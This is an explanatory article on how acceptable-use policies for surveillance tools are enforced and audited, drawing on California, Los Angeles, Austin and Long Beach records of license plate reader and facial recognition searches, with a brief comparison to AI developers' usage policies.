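# Are acceptable-use policies for AI systems enforced in practice?

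## What is an acceptable-use policy, and what does enforcing one involve?

An acceptable-use policy, or usage policy, sets out in writing who may use a tool, what they may and may not do with it, and under what conditions. Websites and providers of public computers have long had such policies. More recently, police forces have written them for software that reads number plates or matches faces, and AI developers have written them for their models. Publishing a policy is easier than ensuring that people follow it or that outsiders can tell whether they do, and audits of police systems have found serious gaps.

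Most policies mix several kinds of restriction:

- Purpose. The policy forbids certain reasons for using the tool, or lists the only permitted ones. Police departments that buy cameras from Flock Safety, the leading US vendor of license plate readers, agree by contract to use them solely for "bona fide investigations" of crime, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, an investigation from August 2026.
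- Users. The policy limits access by job, training or written permission. The limit can be tight or very loose: in 2019, 38 people at the Marin County Sheriff's Office had access to its plate data and 13,000 at the Los Angeles Police Department had access to theirs, by the count in the California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020).
- Inputs. Some policies control what a user may feed into the system, such as which photographs may go into a face search.
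- Sharing. California lets police agencies share plate images only with other public agencies.
- Retention. A retention period is the time an agency may keep data before it must delete it. For the California Highway Patrol it is 60 days, with exceptions for evidence and felony cases.
- Required steps. The user must do something first: state a reason, enter a case number, get a supervisor's approval.

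Retention rules are easier to check than purpose rules. An auditor can test a retention rule by looking for records older than the limit. To test a purpose rule, the auditor has to know why somebody ran a search, and a database holds only what that person typed.

### How the two police tools work

A license plate reader is a camera, fixed to a pole or mounted on a patrol car, with software that reads the plate number in each image. The system stores the number and image with the date, time and place. It also immediately checks the number against lists of wanted plates, called hot lists, and alerts officers to any match. The system keeps the record whether or not the plate matched anything, according to the California State Auditor. Of the 320 million images that Los Angeles had stored, about 400,000, or one in 800, had produced an immediate match.

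Officers can later search that archive by full plate to find one vehicle, by partial plate to find a group of candidates, or by place and time to see every vehicle the cameras recorded there. Flock's software also accepts a description, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. The Washington Post reported that an officer needs a login but no warrant. With enough networked cameras, the sightings can reconstruct a vehicle's movements over days or weeks.

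Flock runs the largest such network in the United States. In 2026 the company told the newspaper it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, recording 20 billion plate scans a month for 140,000 active users. Seets (2026), of the Pew Research Center, put the number of cameras above 100,000 in *What We Know*, using a volunteer-built map instead of company figures. The reach of a single search depends on data sharing between agencies. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agencies commonly search thousands of other networks across the country, even when they have no reason to think the car has left the region.

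Facial recognition starts with a picture of somebody the investigator can't name, perhaps a still from a shop's security camera, called the probe image. Software finds the face in it and converts the face into a string of numbers, designed so that two photographs of the same person give similar strings. It then compares that string with those of every photograph in a gallery, often a collection of police booking photos, and returns a ranked list of the closest candidates with a score for each. Some face in the gallery is always the closest, so unless the operator has set a minimum score, the list can be full of names even when the right person is not in the gallery. An examiner compares the faces by eye, and police policies commonly treat a match as a lead that needs other evidence before an arrest.

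This difference affects the form misuse takes. With plate searches, the typical worry is that an officer will look someone up without a legitimate reason. A face search can break the rules even in a genuine case, if the investigator skips the examiner's comparison or submits a type of image the policy excludes.

### From the rule to the consequence

Enforcement needs six things, in order: a rule, a technical control that blocks or discourages forbidden use, a log of what users did, a review of the log, a decision on whether a particular use broke the rule, and a consequence for whoever broke it.

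In a hypothetical case, a patrol officer searches for his former wife's license plate in his department's system at two in the morning. He enters "investigation" in the field for the search's reason and gets a record of her movements over a month.

Suppose the department's policy permits searches for "any law enforcement purpose" without defining the phrase. The officer says he was worried about her safety, and nobody can show that he broke the policy. A tighter rule, allowing searches only for open criminal cases, would remove that excuse, but he could still run the search because the software doesn't check whether he is following the rule. To stop him, the department needs a control, such as software that refuses a search without a valid case number. Flock has such a setting, but The Washington Post found that agencies decide whether to turn it on. If it is off, or if it accepts any string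 of digits, the search goes through and the department can only catch him afterwards.

Suppose a police officer looks up his former wife's license plate for personal reasons. Catching him requires a log that ties the search to him. If the night shift shares one login, the log may name a sergeant who was off duty. Someone also has to review the log. A lieutenant might notice that one plate was searched fourteen times, always after midnight and always for "investigation". That word could describe a burglary inquiry or a personal search, so from the log alone she can report only a documentation failure, which means the record of a search is missing or too vague to judge. To establish a purpose violation, which is a search made for a reason the policy forbids, she has to check the case files for a case that justified the search. Auditors call this tracing. Even if she finds a violation, the chief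 may only warn the officer informally and let him keep his login.

A missing log harms enforcement more than a weak control does. Later steps can still catch misuse that a control fails to stop, but they need a record to work from. Penalties are often available, but they can be imposed only after someone finds a violation. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told The Washington Post that many departments regard personal use of a police database as grounds for dismissal. At least eight states have made misuse of plate readers a crime.

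AI developers' usage policies share much of this structure. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Kevin Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 developers, found rules against kinds of content (malware, harassment), kinds of activity (using a model's output to train a rival) and whole fields of use (surveillance, weapons development). Developers bind users to these rules through terms of service or a license, and can respond to a breach by limiting a user's queries or closing the account. One difference is that a developer can also train the model to refuse, which goes further than a search box that asks for a case number. Another is that each developer chooses its own prohibitions and keeps its own records. Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers in 2023 and found that all ten published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. A developer may also grant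 a customer looser terms in a private contract, so that the public policy no longer describes what that customer may do. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey had released their main models as open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use, so the developer can set rules for that use but can't monitor or enforce them.

### Why police programs are the best-documented test

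Police departments leave more evidence than AI companies do, because state laws require many of them to keep it and public records laws let outsiders request it. This doesn't mean they are more careful. EFF used such requests to obtain records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies had logged on Flock's license plate reader network between December 2024 and October 2025. Each log entry describes one search by one user, and in principle someone can compare it with a case file. By the Policing Project's count, thirteen states require departments to audit officers' use of plate readers. California and Minnesota have taken very different approaches to these audits.

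California's Senate Bill 34, in force since January 2016, requires an agency that operates license plate readers to write its own usage and privacy policy and post it on its website. The California State Auditor sorts the required contents into six elements: the authorized purposes, the job titles of permitted users, their training, how the agency will monitor the system, the restrictions on selling or sharing data, and how long the agency will keep the data. The statute's list, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, has seven items. It combines users and training into one item and adds two that the auditor's summary omits: the title of the official responsible for the system and the measures for keeping the data accurate.

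A neighboring section, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.90.52*, requires a log of every access with the date and time, the plate or other search terms, the username and the purpose. It also limits use to the purposes named in the agency's policy. Senate Bill 34 therefore lets the agency decide what plate data is for and requires it to follow that policy, so a vague policy is easy to obey.

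Agencies that search the data must also describe a process for periodic audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1013 (Cervantes)* (2026). The requirement doesn't specify how often audits must happen, and in 2020 the state auditor asked the Legislature to set a frequency. The 2026 bill would have gone much further. It would have had the state's Department of Justice audit randomly chosen agencies every year, if funds allowed, and would have barred searches without a valid case number, except by certain state-run task forces. It would also have written the permitted purposes into law: finding people or vehicles that police reasonably suspect of involvement in an offense, and finding missing people. The Assembly's majority leader pulled the bill on the last day of the session, as reported in KALW's *State legislature nixes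 bill that would have restricted sharing license plate data* (2026).

Minnesota wrote its rules for using license plate readers into the statute itself, section 13.824 (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated License Plate Readers*). Within 60 days, agencies must destroy plate data unrelated to an active criminal investigation. Anyone accessing the data must reasonably suspect that it bears on such an investigation, and must each time record the facts behind that suspicion and any case number. Police need a warrant to track a person under investigation, unless an emergency excuses them from getting one. The system must keep an audit trail of every search and response.

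Every two years the agency must arrange an independent audit of how it uses the data, whether it destroys them on time and whether it follows the access rules. The results are public and also go to the state's commissioner of administration. If the commissioner finds a pattern of substantial noncompliance, the agency must switch off all its readers until the commissioner allows them again. A companion section, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated License Plate Reader Policy* (2025), requires police chiefs to "establish and enforce" a written policy that includes discipline standards, and bars any agency without one from using plate readers. On paper, Minnesota law therefore covers most of the steps in enforcement, from the rule to consequences for the agency as well as the officer.

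### "No violations found"

Enforcing a rule is different from verifying that people follow it. A captain who reads every search and reprimands offenders in person is enforcing the policy, but if she writes nothing down, outsiders can't confirm it. A reporter who finds improper searches in a released log has verified that people broke the rule, but can't punish anyone.

For the latest Minnesota audit of Minneapolis police's license plate readers, the city auditor's office reviewed 2023 and 2024 with direct access to the system. The City of Minneapolis' *Minneapolis Police Department Automated License Plate Reader Program Report* (2026) concluded that the police had met every requirement of the statute. It also found that the department had not fully developed or formally approved its procedures for granting access, checking deletion and reviewing who has access. The auditors warned that without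 them, the department might be unable to show consistently that access to the data was authorized and appropriate. Their stated tests included whether written procedures for authorizing access existed and whether staff followed the department's procedures. The report doesn't describe tracing individual searches to case files, so its finding of compliance is stronger evidence about the department's system than about the reason for any one search.

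An audit's findings also depend on how the reviewer picks the searches. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, the public safety department examined every flagged license plate reader search from October 2026 and found all of them within policy, according to Public Media Network's *KDPS Reports on October License Plate Reader Audit to Citizens Review Board* (2026). Whether that result implies anything about the other searches depends on how well the flags work, and an improper search with an ordinary-looking reason may never be flagged.

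Random samples avoid that problem, but they can miss rare violations. Suppose a department runs 10,000 searches in a year, 20 of them improper, and an auditor draws 50 at random. Each draw has a 99.8% chance of being a proper search, so the chance that all 50 are proper is 0.998^50, or about 90%. In that case, the auditor would truthfully report no violations in the sample, even though the department had 20. This calculation also assumes that the auditor would recognize an improper search on sight, which is doubtful when the reason field contains only "investigation".

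## What did California's 2020 audit find, and what had Los Angeles fixed by 2026?

In February 2020, four years after Senate Bill 34 took effect, the California State Auditor reported on whether police were following the law in their use of license plate readers. The Los Angeles Police Department was one of four agencies the auditor examined closely. In July 2026, the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department, published a review of the department's plate reader program.

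### How the state auditor worked

The auditor surveyed 391 police and sheriff's departments, and 381 replied. Of those, 230 used license plate readers, and 96% of those 230 departments said they had a usage policy. The auditor did not verify the survey answers.

The close review covered the Fresno and Los Angeles police departments and the sheriff's offices of Marin and Sacramento counties. The auditor's staff compared each agency's policy with the list in the statute, read its vendor contracts, obtained reports of which outside agencies could see its data, and checked how it opened and closed user accounts. They also analyzed six months of search records from 2019 and checked internal affairs files for cases of plate reader misuse since January 2016.

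This design could show whether an agency was able to catch misuse, but much less about how often misuse happened, because the auditor's published methods don't include tracing searches to case files. The staff used the search records mainly to check the age of the images officers wanted and what officers typed when prompted for a case number and a reason.

### What the four agencies were doing

| | Fresno | Los Angeles | Marin | Sacramento |
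|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Incomplete | None | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| People with access | 231 | 13,000 | 38 | 539 |
| Training required before access | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Case number and reason required for a search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside entities approved to see images | 982 | 58 | 554 | 1,119 |
| Retention period for images | 1 year | At least 5 years | 2 years | 2 years |
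| Any audit of users' searches before the state's audit | No | No | No | No |

The Los Angeles lieutenant who ran the program thought the department's general IT policies covered plate readers. He began drafting a proper policy in October 2019, after the auditor pointed out the gaps. The other three agencies had policies, but none fully explained who could use the system or how the agency would monitor its users. Sacramento's policy didn't restrict data sales because, its administrator said, the office didn't sell any data.

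These findings make the survey's 96% less reassuring. Fresno, Marin and Sacramento could all truthfully have answered that they had a policy, and the auditor thought many other agencies' policies probably had similar gaps.

The answers on data security had the same weakness. Nearly all the agencies with plate readers, including all four in the close review, said their storage met the FBI's security standard for criminal justice information. Fresno, Marin and Sacramento stored their data with a vendor, Vigilant Solutions, but none could show how it had confirmed that Vigilant met the standard, and none of their contracts contained all the recommended safeguards. Los Angeles kept its data in a city data center but relied on the software company Palantir for support. When the auditor asked for the agreement, the department produced two expired contracts and a 2018 extension of its software license,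 none of which included the security terms the FBI requires. The auditor had no evidence that Vigilant was careless with the data, but without the contract terms, the agencies had no guarantee that Vigilant would protect it.

Access was loosest in Los Angeles, which installed the plate reader software on every computer it issued to staff, regardless of their job. None of the four agencies required a supervisor to approve a new account. Administrators in Los Angeles and Marin thought approval was unnecessary because their users could already see records that were more confidential. The auditor disagreed, pointing out that plate readers record drivers whether or not they have a criminal history, and that months of sightings could reveal a driver's politics or religion.

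Closing accounts was a problem too. In Marin, one former employee's account was still active on October 22, 2019, eleven weeks after an email announced their departure. The administrator closed it after the auditor's staff told him. Until then, the former employee could have logged in from any device with an internet connection.

Fresno, Marin and Sacramento had agreed to share images with hundreds of entities across most of the country, using a feature in Vigilant's software that made sharing easy. None kept its own record of when or why it had agreed. All three had approved the Honolulu police, although few cars travel between California and Hawaii, and Fresno's administrator admitted not giving the decision much thought. They had also approved the Missouri Police Chiefs Association, a professional body rather than a public agency, and couldn't explain why. Vigilant told the auditor that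 the Missouri State Highway Patrol was using that account.

Marin lost track of a 2014 decision to share images with three US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) offices. A former administrator had agreed to the sharing, but when his successor checked the sharing report in Vigilant's software in December 2018, it listed no ICE offices. He checked again in August 2019, at the auditor's request, and found three, because Vigilant had changed the report to include inactive accounts. Those accounts couldn't receive images, but if ICE had renewed them, sharing would have resumed without the administrator's knowledge. Marin removed the permissions after he found them. Los Angeles was more careful about sharing than the other audited agencies because it limited access to 58 agencies in its region and had a formal agreement with each.

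Marin and Sacramento also kept expired hot lists well past the two-year limit each had set for images. Marin still had a five-year-old list of sex offenders, and Sacramento had lists as old as six years. Administrators at both agencies had assumed that Vigilant's software deleted old hot lists automatically, as it did old images. The software only stopped issuing alerts from the expired lists, and someone had to delete them by hand.

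No agency had considered how useful old images were when it decided how long to keep them. Among searches that specified a date range, 92% in Fresno and 84% in Sacramento were for images no more than six months old. In Los Angeles, half of the searches were for images more than a year old. Los Angeles therefore had a better case for keeping images longer, but it had never explained this in a policy.

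### Why nobody had audited the searches

State law required periodic audits, and the policies in Fresno and Sacramento provided for them. Fresno's plate reader administrator believed the department's audit division was responsible. The sergeant who had run that division since January 2018 told the auditor he hadn't known about the requirement. Marin's administrator hadn't known about it either. Sacramento's policy assigned the audits to its plate reader administrator, but the officer who held the job until April 2019 said her predecessor had never told her about them. Her successor said he didn't have enough staff.

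Los Angeles also had a technical problem. Its administrators couldn't see the search log directly and had to ask an engineer at the software contractor to extract it. The department had recognized this problem in 2015. It received an audit tool, but later software upgrades made the tool unusable. The California State Auditor agreed that a new tool would help, but pointed out that the department could have requested the data and audited them without one.

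Incomplete and vague search records would have made an audit difficult. Sacramento's users left both the case number and the reason blank in 66% of searches. The other three agencies required users to fill in both fields, but the entries weren't always useful. In Los Angeles, some users entered "investigation" or a description of a vehicle instead of a case number. The auditor concluded that such poor documentation makes it nearly impossible to identify misuse.

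Fresno and Marin started checking searches after the state's audit began. Fresno drew random samples, but could show the auditor only handwritten notes on its method. Marin's administrator looked for searches with no stated reason or an implausible one, such as an investigation that didn't exist. At both agencies the reviewer also used the system, which the auditor considered a conflict of interest.

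### Why an empty misconduct file proves little

The auditor found no cases of plate reader misuse in the four agencies' internal affairs files. Marin's sheriff's office cited this in its defense. The auditor replied that misuse could have gone unnoticed and unreported, particularly because Marin didn't audit its system.

The auditor was right to be cautious, because internal affairs can investigate a search only after somebody notices it. A driver can't know that an officer looked up her plate, and the officer's colleagues may never see it happen. Audits are the main way to discover such searches, and these agencies weren't doing them.

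Suppose officers at one agency made 50 improper searches over four years, and each had a 1% chance of being discovered. The chance that none would be discovered is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The agency would most likely have no recorded misuse, just like an agency where none occurred.

There was also good reason to think that some officers misuse police databases. The auditor cited an Associated Press review that found more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which database misuse led to an officer's firing, suspension or resignation, and another 250 or more that led to reprimands or other lesser discipline. The California Highway Patrol investigated 11 cases of database misuse in 2018 alone, three of which involved improper license plate lookups in a state police database. These figures cover many kinds of database and include only detected misuse, so they don't show how often officers misuse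 plate readers. Still, the four audited agencies had nearly 14,000 users in total, and it would be surprising if none had ever misused the system.

### What the auditor accepted as a fix

The auditor asked the agencies to have complete policies by August 2020, audit plans by February 2021 and a first audit by June 2021. It then published their progress reports word for word, along with its own assessment of each. It rated several recommendations "Fully Implemented" after an agency described what it had done. The published evidence is often thin, though the auditor may have seen supporting documents that it didn't publish.

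In one recommendation, the auditor asked Los Angeles to assess whether its search logs were complete and accurate enough to audit. The department twice reported delays, citing the pandemic and later also the protests after George Floyd's death. In October 2021 it submitted an extract from the policy it had adopted in December 2020. The extract restated the logging rules already in state law and required periodic audits. The California State Auditor marked the recommendation as fully implemented in *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 24 Responses*. The department's published reply included no assessment of the logs, so it didn't address the problem of officers typing "investigation" in the case number field.

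Fresno received the same recommendation about its logs. It replied in one sentence, in *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 12 Responses*, that it had a quarterly audit process to ensure that the logs complied, and the auditor marked the recommendation as fully implemented. Fresno's reply about its first full audit, in *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 14 Responses*, gave the date, June 1, 2021, and the section of its policy that the audit had followed. It included no sample size or findings, but the auditor marked that recommendation as fully implemented too.

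Sacramento missed three rounds of replies on its hot lists and its handling of sharing requests, then answered in October 2021. Its replies were more specific than Fresno's. New hot lists overwrote the old ones at least once a day, and plates that users added by hand expired within 30 days, according to *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 48 Responses*. A ticketing system recorded each sharing request, and staff checked that the requester was a police agency that needed the images, according to *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 46 Responses*. An outsider could test either claim by inspecting the stored lists or asking for some tickets. The auditor accepted both recommendations as fully implemented. During the original audit, Sacramento said it had begun developing a ticketing system more than four years earlier, but it could not produce any sharing records from outside Vigilant's software.

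Marin received the auditor's verdict fastest. The auditor had told it to review its sharing and end any that was inappropriate or unnecessary. By April 2020 Marin had finished the review and decided to keep sharing with an entity listed as California Border Patrol, citing a murder case with several fugitives that could carry the death penalty. It also kept sharing with the Honolulu police, citing daily flights to Hawaii. The flights are a weak reason to share license plate data, since passengers don't bring their cars, but the recommendation had left the decision to Marin. *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 31 Responses* lists the recommendation as fully implemented.

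"Fully Implemented" therefore meant that the department had adopted a written rule for Los Angeles's logs, and that the sheriff's office had reconsidered its decisions for Marin's sharing. It did not mean in either case that the auditor had examined new searches.

### What Los Angeles had fixed by 2026

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) describes a much larger program. The department had 396 cameras in 2019, nearly all on vehicles. By the time of the review, it had access to 298 on poles, 140 on car roofs, about 1,500 inside police cars and seven on trailers. In August and September 2025, these cameras read 210 million plates, about two-thirds as many as the whole archive held at the time of the state's audit.

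The inspector general mainly set out to learn what happened after hot list alerts. The office also described how the department controlled access and checked searches, but didn't itself audit a sample of searches.

The department had made some clear improvements by 2026, having adopted a policy in December 2020 and revised it in 2023. The policy permits official uses including criminal, civil and administrative investigations, "non-criminal investigations" and "situational awareness operations". It is broad enough to be easy to obey, but it does exclude personal searches.

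Officers now have to complete a two-hour online course and pass a quiz before they can search the data. In 2019, the software came with their computers and training was optional. The state auditor recommended refresher training, but the department still doesn't require it.

The department also deactivates accounts after 90 days without use, and an administrator closes the accounts of departing staff every weekday. It adopted this practice after its own Audit Division reviewed the plate reader system in 2022 and found inactive accounts still open. Three years earlier, the department's network manager had described to the state auditor an automated process for deleting accounts. The auditor considered the process reasonable but didn't test it.

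### What was still missing

The 2022 audit was the only formal one that the Office of the Inspector General found. The department presented it to the Police Commission in October of that year, 16 months after the state auditor's deadline for a first audit. The policy called for "periodic" audits, as state law does, so going three and a half years without another apparently didn't violate the policy. The inspector general recommended requiring an audit every year.

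In describing the 2022 audit, the inspector general mentions the idle accounts but doesn't say whether the auditors traced any searches to case files. The Audit Division knew how to check searches against records. For LAPD's *Criminal Offender Record Information Audit*, it obtained officers' searches of criminal history records and set out to test whether source documents supported them. It also checked 46 departing employees against the list of active accounts.

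Between formal audits, the department's Information Technology Bureau makes monthly checks of the terms officers enter when they search plate data. This is a real improvement on 2019, when nobody checked. But the checks are meant to ensure administrative compliance rather than find misconduct, and the bureau doesn't formally document them. Its commanding officer can see the results on request. Without formal records, an outsider can't tell which words the staff looked for, how many suspicious searches they found or what they did about them.

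In July 2025, at the inspector general's request, the bureau checked the logs for "immigration" and "ICE" and reported no matches. The request didn't cover other Department of Homeland Security agencies, and keyword screening misses searches logged with a vague reason.

The reason field remained a problem. To run a search in Flock's application, an officer types case details in one box and a reason in another, then picks an offense from a menu. Motorola, which bought Vigilant in 2019, provides a box for case details and a menu of reasons, some as broad as "crime analysis". The menus make searches easier to count and compare, but officers can still describe a case however they like in the free-text boxes. The inspector general found that the resulting inconsistency made it much harder to audit searches and identify misuse.

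The Los Angeles department had reduced the number of agencies with access to its plate data from 58 to 15, all in California. Its agreements prohibit those agencies from passing the data on, but don't require them to audit their own use. The department doesn't regularly inspect their searches either. It would end an agreement over a violation, but would probably have to learn of the violation from somebody else.

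Vendor agreements were the oldest unresolved problem. In 2020 the department couldn't produce an adequate agreement with Palantir. In 2026 it had no written agreement with Flock or with Axon, which supplies its in-car cameras, on how Flock should protect Axon's plate data. Officers search those data through Flock's application because they can't search them by plate number in Axon's own storage system. The inspector general couldn't establish how much access Flock had to the data. A separate agreement, for 50 cameras that Flock lent the department after the January 2025 Palisades fire, didn't cover data breaches caused by Flock, and the city attorney's signature line was blank.

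Motorola's contract was stronger. It barred the company from giving the department's plate data to ICE and let the department audit Motorola's data security once a year. The inspector general recommended formal agreements with every vendor, and noted that the state auditor had called for better vendor contracts six years earlier.

The department's records of alerts were also incomplete. Axon's software lets an officer choose only one outcome for an alert, and records "no action taken" if the officer chooses nothing. The system for roof-mounted cameras doesn't record outcomes. The inspector general could confirm that alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles and to 74 arrests in two months, but warned that the data didn't fully measure what officers did.

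In another 161 alerts, the camera had read the plate correctly but the car wasn't stolen. The inspector general didn't report how many of these alerts led to a stop, although 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* described them as 161 people whom police had pulled over. In a response quoted by 404 Media, the department generally attributed the errors to other agencies or owners being slow to clear plates from hot lists.

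### After the review

The department's three-year agreement with Flock expired the day after the inspector general's report. On July 14 the Police Commission approved the report's findings and recommendations, according to MyNewsLA.com's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). The recommendations included suspending new cameras and contracts until the city had consulted the public and reassessed its vendors, and amending the policy to make clear that officers could face discipline for misusing plate data.

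In early October the City Council delayed an LAPD pilot program for Axon license plate readers to allow more time to review its privacy protections (Officer.com, *Los Angeles Delays LAPD License Plate Reader Pilot Program Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). On October 27 the council voted 9–6 to veto the pilot, one vote short of the ten it needed, so the program could go ahead (Rainey, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*, 2026).

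## Do the records show whether a search was allowed?

A search log is useful to an auditor only if it records the facts that the policy depends on. The free-text boxes in Los Angeles are one of several ways that logs fall short, and some gaps are much easier to repair afterwards than others.

### How a log fails

Sometimes a search leaves no log, or none that the police department controls. In November 2020 the Los Angeles police learned that some employees had received free trial accounts with Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service, after attending a training course. The department allowed only one face search system, run by the county sheriff, and that system's log would not have shown searches made on Clearview. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department’s Use of Photo Comparison Technology* (2022) reports that the department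 eventually counted 15 employees with Clearview accounts, eight of whom had run 18 searches for work. The department blocked the Clearview website on its computers and told staff not to use outside services.

More often the log exists but officers leave fields blank, as Sacramento's users did in 66% of their plate searches. If the log has the username, time and plate, an auditor can question the officer or look for the plate in case files. This is much slower than looking up a case number, and the officer may not remember a search from months ago. The lack of a matching case doesn't prove misuse, since a legitimate search may never lead to a report.

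A meaningless entry is harder to spot than a blank one because the field looks complete. In April 2023 a detective in Lexington, Kentucky, gave "123456" as the reason for a license plate search. Software or an auditor checking only for blank fields would accept that entry. Lexington's auditors looked further and found that the search was part of a shooting investigation, according to Government Technology's *ALPR Audit Takeaways*. In San Marcos, Texas, police now pick 30 searches a month at random and check that each has a case number and a reason, according to Community Impact's *San Marcos Police Department updates license plate reader policy* (2025). This check reliably catches a made-up case number only if the reviewer tries to look up the case.

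Vague entries, such as the "investigation" that a Lexington patrol officer typed in May 2023, can accurately describe forbidden searches as well as permitted ones. In both Lexington cases, the auditors contacted supervisors to make sure the employees gave more detail in future. A later audit found that most officers, but not all, were doing so.

The last kind of failure, and the easiest to overlook, occurs when officers fill in every field properly but the log has no field for the fact that determines whether the search was allowed. If a policy limits searches to felonies and the log holds only a case number, an auditor can open the case and find the offense. The auditor can't recover the fact from the records if nobody wrote it down anywhere.

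### Austin's undocumented searches

Austin's city council suspended police use of license plate readers in 2020, then authorized a one-year trial that began in March 2024. The council set unusually tight limits. Officers could use the data to detain or arrest people only for felonies, the more serious misdemeanors, and minor offenses that were hate or sex crimes. They couldn't use it to investigate people over their immigration status, access to reproductive care, or activities that the First Amendment protects. Because these limits depend on why officers used the data, a log that didn't record the reason for each search would lack much of the information needed to check whether they complied.

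The council also told the city auditor to review the trial. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) covers the first three quarters, from March to December 2024. The auditors read all 286 forms that officers had filed after stopping a driver, or trying to, because of a plate reader alert. They compared each justification with the council's rules, asked the police for more information where needed, and found no unjustified stops.

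Reading every form is a stronger method than sampling, and the result is reassuring about the stops that officers documented. It doesn't cover stops for which officers filed no form. It is also weak evidence about searches of the archive, because an officer could look up a plate without stopping anyone.

The department kept better records of its own hot list than of those searches. To add a plate by hand, an officer had to submit a form justifying the entry, and the department approved 20 of 27 requests. For archive searches, the auditors had to rely on what officers typed into the system. They reported, without giving numbers, that some searches lacked a case number, which the department's General Order 344 required, and that some appeared to lack a reason.

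The police supplied numbers in June 2025, two weeks after the auditors presented their report to the council. In an email that The Austin Chronicle obtained, Assistant Chief Sheldon Askew told council aides that more than 20% of searches in the second quarter of 2024 had neither a case number nor a clear reason that the council allowed. The share was 11% in the third quarter, 16% in the fourth, and above 20% again in the first quarter of 2025. Askew also wrote that neither the council's resolution nor department policy required a case number. The auditor had concluded that the policy did require one.

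In its response to the audit, the department said its own reviews had found a high degree of compliance and that the gap was mainly in documentation. That is plausible, since officers searching for a stolen car have more urgent work than filling in forms, and Lexington's "123456" turned out to be a real case. But the department declined to tell council offices or the auditor why officers had run the undocumented searches, saying that disclosure could harm active investigations. It could have addressed that concern by letting the auditors trace a sample in confidence. Inexperience with a new system doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the share of undocumented searches fell at first but then rose for two quarters.

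Even if the paperwork explanation is right about nearly all of these searches, misuse could still be more common among them than among documented searches. Suppose officers run 1,000 searches, of which 10 are improper, and leave the record incomplete for 20% of the proper searches and 60% of the improper ones. Then 198 proper and six improper searches would lack a usable record. About 97% of these undocumented searches would be legitimate, but the rate of misuse would still be about six times as high as among the documented ones, and nobody could identify the six improper searches from the log alone.

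The numbers in that example are invented. In Austin, the department couldn't show from its log that a large share of searches were allowed, though the evidence doesn't establish that any officer searched for a forbidden purpose. The council had permitted the program only under strict limits, so the inadequate log was a serious failure even if every search was proper.

In late April 2025 the department began requiring officers to choose a reason for each search from a menu that matched the council's rules. The menu prevents blank entries, but checking whether the recorded reason is acceptable no longer measures compliance, because the software offers only acceptable reasons. An officer looking up a former partner could select "stolen vehicle."

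A mandatory case number would have been more useful, since a reviewer can compare it with a case file. The department expected Flock to add that requirement by October 1, 2025. The department also said that sergeants in its auto theft unit were reviewing search histories alongside police reports. That comes closer to tracing a search to a case than checking for blank fields does.

Reviewers in the department's risk management unit previously asked officers or their supervisors to correct incomplete entries. This improves the log, but a reason added at a reviewer's request is weaker evidence than one entered before the search, so an auditor needs to see both the original entry and the correction. Flock's chief executive said that search reasons would remain permanently in an audit trail, according to FOX 7 Austin's *License plate readers in Austin will end after privacy concerns*, but a permanent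 record can't show why an officer ran a search if the reason was left blank.

Austin didn't run the program long enough to test the remedy. On June 3, the city manager withdrew a proposed extension of the program after dozens of people came to City Hall to oppose it (Community Impact, *Austin to halt police license plate reader program after public pushback*, 2025). The program was due to end on June 30 (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin's automatic license plate reader program will end June 30*), three months before Flock's deadline for the case number field. Council member Mike Siegel expected the police to ask for plate readers again that fall, perhaps from another company (The Austin Chronicle, *Austin Rejects Mass Surveillance Amid Mass Deportations*).

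### "PDPROTEST" in Long Beach

In Long Beach, California, the labels on police facial recognition searches were too vague to show whether officers had searched for looters or peaceful protesters. The city's police used a mugshot database run by the Los Angeles County sheriff, whose policy required a case number on every request. The sheriff's staff were supposed to check and approve each request before the search.

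A local watchdog group, CheckLBPD.org, obtained the log through a public records request that took 16 months. It covered more than 4,000 searches between 2009 and 2020. FORTHE, a Long Beach news outlet, reported in *‘This Doesn’t Look Good’* that at least 1,016 of them had neither a case number nor a reference to a suspected crime, excluding training, test and missing person searches. In 711 cases the reason was "PDPROTEST" or a variation of it, in 161 it was "Suspect ID", and in 141 both fields were blank.

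All the "PDPROTEST" searches date from June to November 2020. They followed a large protest on May 31 over police brutality, during which a smaller group looted and vandalized businesses. The police said a task force had searched for looting suspects using images from security cameras, and that investigators had used one broad label because the hundreds of suspects didn't have separate case numbers. The task force's work led to 78 arrest warrants, and police sent another 79 cases to prosecutors.

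Given those figures, many of the searches were probably part of a real criminal investigation. But the figures don't account for all 711 searches, and the label names the protest rather than a crime. Mohammad Tajsar, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, said it would be illegal to search for people merely because they had attended the protest. Greg Buhl of CheckLBPD.org said nobody could tell from the available data whether this was a legitimate looting investigation. Even without a case number, a note of which shop's camera had supplied each image would have made that much easier to judge.

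The police had no explanation for the "Suspect ID" entries, but said they were reviewing them and would give staff refresher training. County staff had also approved requests without case numbers, so both the department's check and the county's had failed.

After these searches, the police chief issued a special order limiting facial recognition to people whom officers reasonably suspect of a crime, or who can't identify themselves because of incapacity or death. The order also forbids uses that violate the First Amendment. The rule is now clearer, but an auditor who found "PDPROTEST" in the log today still couldn't tell from the log alone whether an officer had followed it.

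### The missing field in Los Angeles

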